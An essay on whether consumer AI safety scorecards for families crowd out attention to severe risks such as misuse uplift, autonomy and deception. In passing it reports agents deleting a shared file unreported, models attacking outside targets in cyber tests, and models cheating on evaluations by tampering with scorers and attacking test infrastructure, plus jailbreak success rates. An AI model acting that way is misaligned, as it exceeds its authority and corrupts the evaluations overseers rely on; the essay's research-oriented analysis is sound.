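# Can Consumer Safety Scorecards for AI Crowd Out Attention to Severe Risks?

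## What a safety scorecard is and what the worry claims

A parent whose fourteen-year-old has started using Claude, a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic, can look up how risky it is. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, rates its overall risk "Moderate" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). The parent then has to work out whether that rating covers the conversations a teenager might have with Claude or everything that could go wrong with it.

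This scorecard covers conversations with Claude in which testers posed as users aged 13 to 17. The testers looked at content, age-appropriateness, mental health and emotional attachment. Their list of test areas doesn't include biological weapons or how Claude behaves when it works for hours unattended.

A rating like this is a safety scorecard, which is a published rating that turns several tests or judgements of an AI product, model or company into grades, scores or ranks. It is also consumer-facing, meaning that its publisher wrote it for people choosing or using a product, not for regulators or engineers. Some people worry that readers will take a good consumer-facing score as a verdict on safety as a whole, and that this will draw attention away from risks that could hurt very large numbers of people. That worry combines several claims, some about what scorecards contain and others about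 what people do after reading them, and each can be true or false independently of the others.

### How a rater builds one

The rater starts by choosing which risks to look for, and a risk left off the list can't affect the grade. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* lists eight principles, such as keeping children safe and handling data responsibly. It sets five "Red Lines" within them, where a failure can do extreme and often irreversible damage to a child: suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, disordered eating, and the reinforcement of delusional beliefs. The organisation rates "impact to kids today" and leaves out possible future harms.

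The next step is testing. Common Sense Media's researchers take on teenage personas, from curious to provocative, and often repeat a prompt because a chatbot's replies vary. The choice of test can narrow the list of risks a second time. The first version of AILuminate, a chatbot benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, limits each test to one prompt and one graded reply, so it cannot detect hazards that appear only in longer exchanges.

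Scorecard makers then grade the results against either a fixed standard or a moving one. Common Sense Media currently wants a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. AILuminate mostly compares a chatbot with a reference system. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines "Good" as 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference system, and "Poor" as more than 3 times as many. So if the reference system gives a violating answer to 2% of prompts, a chatbot that does so on 1% to 3% of them is "Good". Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed standard, which is violating answers to under 0.1% of prompts.

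Raters combine grades in different ways. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, had seven experts grade companies in six domains, each using their own weights, and averaged the results. An average is a compensatory score, meaning that a good result on one item can make up for a bad result on another. For that reason, Common Sense Media refuses to average. It uses a table of likelihood against consequence, which rates a severe harm "High" even when testers think it unlikely, and "Unacceptable" at any greater likelihood. Such a table would rate even a small chance of mass casualties "High" if mass casualties were among the harms testers looked for.

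Finally, the rater publishes the scorecard for a particular audience. Bruce Reed, who heads AI work at Common Sense Media, said in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) that "our audience is the parents, they want a straight answer". He said the scope is narrow because about a dozen national safety institutes already work on national security and existential risks, and none of them work on immediate harms to children. This seems fair. Common Sense Media (2026) models its approach on car crash tests, which aren't expected to measure exhaust fumes. The worry about crowding out attention to severe risks doesn't assume that any rater has done a bad job.

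### Products, models and companies

A model is the trained system that generates replies. A product is what the public uses, and it combines a model with settings, filters, age checks and an interface. Raters grade models, products and the companies behind them, and one developer can get very different grades for each.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a good example, because it received all three kinds of rating in the second half of 2026:

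- For the product, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* gave ChatGPT the worst available label in October, "Unacceptable Risk", for everyone under 18.
- For the model, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a firm that tests AI systems for security and safety, recorded GPT-6.2 Astra cheating on ordinary tasks in only 0.8% of runs.
- For the company, the Future of Life Institute's experts awarded a C in July, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Only Anthropic did better, with a C+.

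These results are compatible. ChatGPT for Teens isn't a separate model. It is a set of prompts, filters and interface features that OpenAI switches on for teenage accounts, and some of the worst failures lay there. Common Sense Media's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, and no alert reached the parent. A test of the bare model would never find that. Nor would a test of either the model or the product reveal whether a company has weakened its promise to pause development, which is the sort of thing the company index covers. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the company scores don't certify how safely any individual model performs. (The dates differ too: GPT-6.2 Astra came out about six weeks after the product rating, so the two raters weren't testing the same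 underlying system.)

Even products from the same developer can receive different ratings. Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" and OpenAI's video generator Sora "Unacceptable Risk" on the same day.

### Chatbot harms and severe risks

A chatbot harm is harm to a user, or someone close to the user, that arises in conversation and that a tester can look for by sending prompts and grading replies. In the Claude assessment, for example, Claude refused to give details about harmful substances to a tester who had shown signs of suicidal thinking, but gave the details when the tester opened a new chat.

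Severe risk here means the chance of harm on a very large scale. Common Sense Media also calls its Red Lines "severe harms", and for a family a child's suicide is as severe as harm gets, but the two uses of the word differ in scale. California's SB 53, a 2025 act on the most capable AI models, provides one measure of that scale. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Three routes to harm on that scale matter for the argument about scorecards.

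Autonomy risk is the risk that an AI system takes consequential actions nobody authorised. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a small case from Gray Swan's tests. An agent, which is an AI system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, had the job of freeing up shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The same failing looks much worse in the incidents that prompted *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026). In those incidents, AI systems attacked real outside targets during cybersecurity tests.

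Deception is an AI system misleading its users, developers or testers about what it is doing or can do. A coding agent that reports a successful test it never ran is deceiving its user. A model that deliberately fails a test for dangerous abilities would be deceiving its developer, which is more alarming because the developer uses the result to decide on safeguards. Much of the danger in deception comes from disabling checks that would have caught other problems.

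Misuse uplift is the extra ability an AI system gives someone who wants to cause serious harm, compared with what they could do without it. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that in 2025 several companies released models with stronger safeguards because their own testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, drawing on the same international report, notes that it is uncertain how much such help adds to the real danger, because these weapons are difficult to make in practice. SB 53 includes a comparison similar to the one in the definition, since it excludes risks that come from publicly accessible information.

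Chatbot harm and severe risk sometimes overlap. If a chatbot helps an angry user plan an attack, that is a conversation failure, which a tester can find by sending prompts. It is also misuse uplift if the plan is better than the one the user would have made alone. Something close to this happened in child-safety tests that Common Sense Media describes in Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Companions Are Not Kids' Friends*, where an AI companion (a chatbot that plays a friend or partner) gave out a recipe for napalm. Grading such replies shows how often the chatbot refuses, but measuring how much the recipe would have helped requires knowing what the person could have found anyway. Some companions in those tests also misled users by claiming to be real, which is a kind of deception, though the damage mostly stays within the conversation.

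Chatbot harms can also add up. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and at that scale even a rare failure affects many people without causing one large incident. Someone could reasonably think these harms deserve most of the public's attention.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the worry runs like this:

1. Consumer-facing scorecards omit severe risks.
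2. The harms they score do not stand in for the risks they omit.
3. Readers or companies treat a partial score as an overall verdict.
4. This reduces the attention, concern, safety work or regulation directed at severe risks.

Published AI scorecards supply illustrations of these premises, but an illustration is a long way from evidence that a premise holds in general.

The claim that scorecards omit severe risks applies only to consumer-facing ones, and anyone can check it by reading them. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on "existential safety", and Gray Swan lists catastrophic risks separately from general ones. Developers also cover severe risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, has sections on deception, biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, though few parents choosing a chatbot will read it.

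Premise 2 would be false if the models that treat teenagers well also tended to be the ones that refuse to help with weapons and stay within their instructions. A conversation score would then help predict severe risk, and readers would lose little if the card left severe risk out.

Premise 3 concerns how people read scorecards. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* describes a similar mistake in how people judge the chatbots themselves. Parents and teenagers see a chatbot cope with homework and assume it is equally reliable on mental health, which gives them a "false sense of security". A label might have the same effect. Common Sense Media's *New Analysis of Generative AI Chatbots Shows Signs of Improvement and Risks* (2024) rated Claude's risk as "minimal", and a hurried reader could easily take that to cover every kind of risk. MLCommons seems to expect some people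 to read too much into its grades, since its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* warns against relying solely on them for safety assessments. A company might also encourage the misreading by advertising a good grade and keeping quiet about the rest, as a polluter does in greenwashing.

The last premise is the hardest to establish, and it doesn't follow from the other three. A scorecard can't reduce a parent's attention to biological weapons if the parent never thought about them. The fair comparison is with having no scorecard, not with having a perfect one that covers everything. Premise 4 can also be true without premise 3. A developer may understand that a grade is partial and still move engineers onto whatever it measures, because customers look at it. Evidence that parents read scorecards carefully would therefore not rule out the worry. The shift is also a loss only if the attention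 taken from severe risks is worth more than the attention added to chatbot harms. No study of scorecards can settle that, because it is a judgement about priorities.

"Crowding out" usually means that one thing causes less of another, and here it covers four effects. Attention is what people notice, read and talk about, and evidence of it would include news coverage and searches. Concern is how worried people are, which takes a survey or an experiment to measure. Safety work is the staff, computing time and testing that developers and researchers devote to a risk, only part of which outsiders can see. Regulation is the laws that legislators pass and the rules that agencies enforce. Any of these can change without the others changing. Someone can read less about AI catastrophes and stay just as frightened of them, and a legislature can work on chatbots for children without dropping a bill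 on catastrophic risk. Reed told Hendrix that Common Sense Media had helped pass a broader California safety law on frontier models that was not aimed at children, and that it was also pushing for chatbot guardrails in the state.

A scorecard could also increase attention to severe risks. Common Sense Media's assessment of Claude is mostly about teenagers' conversations, but the organization also used it to tell parents that Anthropic had dropped a promise not to train models above a certain capability without guaranteeing adequate safety measures in advance. A bad grade might raise concern about severe risks even if the assessment doesn't mention them. A parent who reads that ChatGPT is an "Unacceptable Risk" may trust OpenAI less about everything, including weapons. If scores for some risks do affect how people see others in this way, the danger comes mainly from good scores, and recent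 consumer ratings have not been very good. The mildest rating that Hendrix listed in May 2026 was Claude's "moderate".

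## What current AI scorecards measure and leave out

The first premise was that consumer-facing scorecards omit severe risks. This can be tested directly, without evidence from other fields, because the scorecards are public. However, severe risks have their own scorecards. When Common Sense Media opened its Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026, CNN's Duffy noted in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* that existing outside safety groups largely focused on societal and existential risks, from job loss to human extinction, rather than on consumer-friendly ratings of everyday use. If she is right, child-safety ratings cover an area that most watchdogs had neglected because they were already focused on severe risks.

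Six scorecards give a fair picture of what the public can find. Two are about children: KORA Apps, which KORA introduced in *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, and the assessments from Common Sense Media's new institute. The other four deal mainly with severe risks or with how companies prepare for them. The Future of Life Institute has an index of companies, and Gray Swan has a tracker of models. The Risk Index, which the Center for AI Safety announced in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, also ranks models. SaferAI, a nonprofit, ranks companies' published plans for managing dangerous AI.

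In the table, "partly" means that the publisher looks at something close to the risk but not at the risk itself.

| Publisher and scorecard | Audience | What it rates | Chatbot harms | Autonomy | Deception | Misuse uplift | One overall grade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Safety Institute, risk assessments | Parents and schools | Products | Yes | No | Partly (posing as a person) | No | Yes, five risk levels |
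| KORA, KORA Apps | General public | Apps | Yes | None reported | None reported | None reported | Yes, A to E |
| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | Specialists and general public | Companies | Partly (benchmarks and incidents) | Partly (company precautions) | Partly (company precautions) | Partly (whether companies test for it) | Yes, letter grade |
| Center for AI Safety, Risk Index | Readers who follow AI | Models | Partly (false or overconfident answers) | Partly (text games) | Yes | Partly (answers to risky biology questions) | Yes, 0 to 100 |
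| SaferAI, framework ratings | Mainly specialists | Company plans | No | Partly (company plans) | Partly (company plans) | Partly (company plans) | Yes, a ranking |
| Gray Swan, Frontier Hazard Tracker | Public and press | Models | Yes | Yes | Partly (cheating) | Partly (strength of safeguards) | None on its main page |

Nobody in the table measures misuse uplift directly, including the publishers who care most about it.

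### Ratings written for families

The Youth AI Safety Institute started with a budget of $20 million a year, some of it from the industry it rates. Its *We're crash-testing AI* lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as funders, alongside family foundations and wealthy individuals. The institute reserves full control over what it publishes. The funding doesn't seem to have made it lenient toward OpenAI, since ChatGPT got the worst available label five months after the launch.

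Duffy notes that the institute's comparison with car crash tests is imperfect because a car changes little once it is on sale, while an AI model can gain new abilities and risks every week or month. A rating can therefore go out of date even for the harms it covers.

The institute's review questions are broad enough to include severe risks, but its tests leave them out. Common Sense Media has reviewers ask whether a product could give explicit instructions for harmful activities, whether it needs meaningful human control, and how it affects the climate and jobs. Taken literally, those questions could cover weapons and unsupervised agents. But the test plans are based on how children and teenagers use a product, and the harms that get special scrutiny are all harms to a child.

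KORA uses one AI to play a child, aged 10 to 12 or 13 to 17, and a second AI to grade the conversation. Its staff also check what each app does outside the chat, such as how sign-up works and what the privacy policy allows. They combine the two parts into a score out of 100 and a letter grade.

Of the 11 popular apps tested, none got an A and only one got a B, and 47% of the 1,144 conversations failed. When a simulated child in KORA's tests wanted to grow closer to a man in his twenties, seven apps offered advice on how to do so. Ten let the child share a full name, an address and a school schedule without warning the child. The apps looked safer on their settings pages than in conversation, which is a good reason to test conversations.

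All 26 of KORA's risks are child-safety risks. KORA's disclosed limits are that an AI stands in for a real child, short chats miss what builds up over weeks, the tests covered only English in the United States, and apps change quickly. The list doesn't mention harms outside child safety. This isn't deceptive, since the announcement is plainly about children, but a parent who sees only the letter grade has no indication that it leaves out other harms.

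### The assessment of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, promising stronger built-in protections, alerts to parents about dangerous chats, and a Study mode that parents could schedule. The Youth AI Safety Institute had just finished testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts, so it ran the same prompts again to see what had changed. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after.

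The most important part was a set of 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical service. ChatGPT offered at least one of these in 77% of replies before the launch and 74% after it. The share of replies that included a hotline fell from 33% to 23% overall, and from 63% to 3% on depression prompts.

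Other results improved. ChatGPT encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult in 94% of replies, up from 87%, and named a hotline in 58% of replies about substance use, up from 4%. Clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound. ChatGPT also mostly refused the testers' worst requests, such as those for self-harm methods or plans for restricting food. The deciding factor in the rating was its failure to connect teenagers in trouble with someone who could help.

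The parental alerts did badly too. No alerts came on the new accounts, where testers kept up crisis conversations for between five minutes and an hour. Four came during the longer mental-health tests, which ran for weeks. Before the launch, one came three hours after the first crisis-level message and another three days after. The two after the launch came within an hour. The institute inferred that alerts depend on a build-up of worrying messages and not on how serious any one message is. This fits the pattern, but it is a guess, because the institute couldn't see how the system works.

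A teenager could easily escape study mode by deleting a short prefix from a message, and ChatGPT would then complete the homework. Testers also opened several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and talked like middle-school students for a week, sometimes giving their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts to teen mode.

The institute rated ChatGPT on each of its eight principles:

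- "Unacceptable Risk" for keeping kids and teens safe and for putting people first.
- "High" for effectiveness, human connection, use of data, and transparency and accountability.
- "Moderate" for fairness and trustworthiness.

ChatGPT's overall rating was "Unacceptable Risk". If the institute had numbered its five levels from one to five and averaged ChatGPT's ratings, the result would have been exactly "High".

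An OpenAI spokesperson told Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, that the tests didn't accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice. The company made four specific complaints, some stronger than others.

It said first that many of the alert tests took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which takes about three hours. The institute checked and found that some of its accounts had passed the three-hour mark and others hadn't, but it didn't publish how many were in each group. The objection therefore weakens the finding about new accounts, but it can't explain all of the missing alerts.

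The complaint about age prediction is stronger. OpenAI says it can take up to two weeks to decide that a user is under 18 because it deliberately relies on several signals, not just a stated age. The testers stopped after seven days. Their result shows that a 13-year-old can spend a week on an adult account without the full teen protections, which parents may well care about, but not that the system never works.

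OpenAI says its own larger-scale data show more hotlines reaching users under 18 over the same period. Both sides could be right, because OpenAI's figure, as Fried reports it, concerns how often hotlines appear, while the institute checked whether they appear when a psychiatrist would want one. The institute also found that ChatGPT offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that didn't call for any. If those unnecessary referrals included hotlines, they would raise OpenAI's figure without helping anyone.

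OpenAI and the institute disagree mainly about whether teenagers should be able to leave Study mode, not about the evidence. OpenAI says it deliberately allowed this after consulting education experts and teenagers. The institute thinks a parental control should let parents prevent it.

The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the fall in hotline referrals may have nothing to do with the teen settings. This matters for the claim that some protections got worse, but much less for the rating, because ChatGPT fell short of the institute's standard for crisis referral in both rounds.

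Whatever one makes of the dispute, this consumer scorecard raised alarm rather than offering reassurance. The institute asked OpenAI to pause marketing the product and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer something safe. It also warned that the teen mode could give parents "false confidence in guardrails that frequently don't work", a misreading close to the one in premise 3. But that confidence would come from OpenAI's product and marketing, and the scorecard was an attempt to correct it. A parent would learn nothing from the findings about biological weapons or agents that exceed their instructions, but would be unlikely to conclude from them that OpenAI had safety under control.

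### Scorecards that cover severe risks

The Future of Life Institute covers the most ground. For its Summer 2026 index, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and passed it to the expert panel. The panel graded each company against absolute standards, so a company couldn't do well merely by beating weak rivals. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and for the rest the panel had only public material. These are the grades:

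| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
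| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

No company scored above a D+ for existential safety in the institute's table, though its written summary gives the highest grade as C-. This domain covers a company's plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. It makes up a sixth of the overall grade because all six domains count equally.

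These grades mostly measure how well companies have prepared. On misuse uplift, the panel considered whether companies run controlled trials to measure how much an AI system adds to someone's ability to cause harm. No company had done so for the flagship models in the index, so readers can't learn from the grades how large the danger is. The Future of Life Institute also can't verify most of what companies tell it, and it has little information about practices they keep private, such as their protections against model theft.

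The index also has a gap, because its "Current Harms" domain relies heavily on benchmarks, including Stanford's HELM Safety and tests from the Center for AI Safety. The institute concedes that benchmarks miss self-harm, AI-associated psychosis and wrongful deaths, although the panel did consider lawsuits over such cases. One reviewer thought the usual definition of dangerous capabilities was too narrow, and called the resulting focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". A parent worried about a depressed 15-year-old would learn far more from the ChatGPT for Teens assessment than from OpenAI's C grade for current harms.

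Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts like its own. Its models are open-weight, meaning customers can download and modify them, and it says those customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The point is fair, since a company grade won't capture those controls, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Mistral has published no safety framework.

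Gray Swan tests how models behave. It launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The catastrophic risks it covers are chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The general risks include harmful content and the way AI systems interact with people, so the tracker also covers some chatbot harms.

For weapons, Gray Swan's researchers use jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, and record how often a single attempt succeeds. Attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A rate like 2.9% can sound safer than it is, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, 24 attempts would give about even odds of at least one success. The rate also doesn't measure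 how useful the answers would be to an attacker.

The loss-of-control benchmark tests whether agents cheat on ordinary work. Faisal reports that Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected, so the results are relevant to both deception and autonomy. But coverage varies by test and model. Gray Swan had tested 54 models on weapons and only 20 on cheating, and it had 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra but eight for Gemini 4 Neon. An overall grade based on such uneven results would be hard to defend, and the tracker's main page doesn't show one.

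The Center for AI Safety averages six tests into a single score from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Two test for deception, one by measuring how easily pressure can get a model to give deliberately false answers and the other by checking for strategic deceit in text-based scenarios. The rest cover risky biology questions, jailbreaks, harmful actions in text adventure games, and overconfidence on difficult academic questions. Because the score is a plain average, a model can offset a worse result on risky biology questions with a better result on overconfidence.

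When the Center launched the index in late 2025, it called Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model, based on an average score of 33.6, even though none of the six tests involves a distressed teenager. A severe-risk scorecard can evidently lead to an overall verdict, just as a child-safety scorecard can.

SaferAI rates what companies promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, which uses SaferAI's list of indicators, the rating covers how companies identify risks, set thresholds, reduce dangers and assign responsibility. Promises are an unreliable basis for a rating, because a company could score well for a plan and drop the best part of it within months. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a separate assessment of the same kind of document, found that companies have sometimes weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that most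 have no independent check on their safety decisions.

Other severe-risk ratings exist, usually for specialists. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes indices intended for policymakers, researchers and developers, which cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Over a year, the highest recorded index rose 31% for cyberattacks and 38% for biological risk.

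### Where the first premise holds

Premise 1 is true of product ratings written for families, but not of every safety rating the public can read. The Youth AI Safety Institute doesn't test for autonomy risk or misuse uplift, and it covers deception only when a chatbot presents itself as something like a person. KORA's published findings don't cover severe risks at all.

The Future of Life Institute's index is hard to classify because it is meant for general audiences as well as specialists, uses familiar school grades, and includes a domain for existential safety. Someone could use it to choose a chatbot, but they would be choosing by company and wouldn't learn which settings protect a 14-year-old. Model scores have similar limits. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* says of its own field that a parent can't tell from a leaderboard number alone whether a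 product is safe enough or what to do next.

No scorecard in the table both rates the product a family uses and tests that product for severe risks. A parent who wants both has to find and combine two ratings, and probably won't. Parents are more likely to come across the child-safety rating. Common Sense Media told Duffy that its platforms have 150 million monthly users. Two decades of film, game and app reviews probably account for most of that audience, and how many of those users read the AI ratings is unknown.

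Few current scorecards both omit severe risks and give good scores. The closest among the child-safety ratings are KORA's single B and Claude's "Moderate" rating. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026), which is not a child-safety rating, is a closer match. It grades models on human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and the avoidance of socially harmful actions, and it gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an A. "Socially harmful actions" might cover some weapons questions, but the certificate has no separate criterion for weapons or autonomous behaviour. EuroSafeAI marks its scores as preliminary, but readers could easily miss that caveat beside an A and the words "Safe AI Certificate".

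Bruce Reed told Hendrix that he wants testing that will "reassure users and parents around the world", and that he hopes companies will fix the harms the institute exposes. If they do, their ratings should improve, even if their models remain just as dangerous in ways the institute doesn't test.

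## Why severe risks are hard to put on a consumer scorecard

None of the six publishers compared above measures misuse uplift directly, even though some of them exist because of severe risks, so carelessness or industry pressure can't fully explain the gap. Severe risks are harder to measure than chatbot harms, and findings about them are harder to publish safely. People outside the company can't see some of these risks, and knowing about them does little to help any one buyer. Most of the evidence for these claims comes from research on testing AI, not from studies of scorecards, and the point about buyers rests on reasoning alone.

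### Grading a reply and measuring uplift

When a tester poses as a suicidal teenager, the chatbot's reply contains all the evidence the tester needs, and clinicians mostly agree on how to rate it. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and AI-played users, and three clinicians rated each one independently. Their agreement was 0.77, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An AI judge using the same form matched the clinicians' consensus at 0.81. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and they had mixed opinions of how realistic the simulated users were. So raters can apply this standard consistently, but it is less clear whether it predicts harm to real people.

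A rater can use an AI judge to test chatbots on a very large scale. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety criteria by default, and 24.9% when their instructions identified the user as a teenager. Parents can't see which instructions an app uses, so a gap that large is a reason to distrust any single score. Still, both figures have a clear meaning, and a rater could repeat the test for each new model.

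Misuse uplift depends on what people manage to do after the conversation, so researchers measure it with an uplift trial, in which they randomly assign volunteers to work with or without an AI system. Everyone attempts the same task, and the uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. The assignment is random because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or motivated to begin with.

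*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked without human guidance on tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

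In a study by Hong and colleagues, four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%). A rater would be wrong to turn this into a reassuring grade, because so few people finished that the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks put the likeliest effect at about 1.4 times the success rate, though that estimate was also compatible with no effect.

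Other trials have produced different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, which required no manual lab skill, and those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts write attack plans with or without an unreleased model. Experts rated the plans without knowing which had been written with the model's help. The ratings showed material uplift for radiological weapons but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings are informed guesses about what would have worked. The developer then added safeguards, and the model fell below the threshold when retested.

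It's unclear which of these results a label should carry. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of model, task and people, not about AI in general, but a consumer grade has to generalise much further.

Trials are also slow. According to an organiser's account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The organiser thinks the main shortage is of people who can run such trials. Money is a smaller obstacle, since $1.9 million is less than a tenth of the Youth AI Safety Institute's annual budget.

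The age of the results is a harder problem to fix. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's notebooks and chat transcripts. Of the 56 people the original analysis had counted as choosing the right materials in one of the core tasks, only 29 went on to use the right DNA fragments and method, partly because the models gave bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. A parent could learn little about the chatbots on sale now from a 2025 grade.

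The METR piece suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every release. Scorecards could draw on the results, but raters would have to trust the cheaper tests between trials.

### Models that cheat on the tests

Autonomy and deception are easier to test for than misuse uplift, because they concern what the model itself does. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models for lying under pressure, deliberately underperforming in evaluations, and copying themselves to other machines under threat of termination. None of this requires a trial with human volunteers, so the cost of uplift trials doesn't explain why family scorecards omit autonomy and most kinds of deception.

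Another weakness of these tests is that models cheat on them. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which the UK's AISI published in July 2026, covers tests in which a model must hack into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is forbidden or outside the task, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the machine that runs the test. Every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time.

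In one case, AISI had set up a test wrongly, so no model could solve it. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert. Asking models afterwards whether they had cheated was of limited use, because they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't assume that they meant to deceive anyone. Its figures are minimums because the AI monitor it used to search for cheating may have missed some cases. The figures also come only from hacking tests.

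Suppose a model solves 60 out of 100 hacking tasks, ten of them by cheating. A rater who misses the cheating will publish a score of 60. Deducting the ten could make the score too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of them legitimately, so its true score is somewhere between 50 and 60. If a rival scores 55 without cheating, the scores don't show which model is better at hacking.

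The 60 may overstate the model's dangerous ability. But if the safety grade is meant to cover autonomy risk, the cheating is the important result, and a rater who publishes only the 60 leaves it out.

AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing results, and as far as they know, no undetected cheating has inflated them. A rater covering dozens of models would struggle to find the time to do the same. Cheating is less of a problem in ratings of crisis replies because there is no hidden answer for the chatbot to find. These ratings can still be gamed, though, and Common Sense Media warns that a company can raise its score on a benchmark without removing the harm behind it.

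### Tests that are too sensitive to publish

People are more likely to trust a rating if they can see how the rater reached it. That openness can be dangerous when the test measures whether an AI can help someone build a weapon. The questions might show an attacker which steps experts consider difficult, and the correct answers could help more directly.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Developers would disclose the number of questions, the grading method, an example question with a response, and how well people do on the same test. If those details could help someone misuse AI, the paper recommends that developers leave them out of the public report and show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would add its own statement to the report.

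In practice, researchers can often publish a good deal. Hong and colleagues asked an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts to consider the risks of publishing their trial, and the board approved publication. The problem is not unique to severe risks. Mock and colleagues withheld their full scenarios and transcripts because some involve requests for suicide methods or disclosures of abuse, but they published their results and grading criteria.

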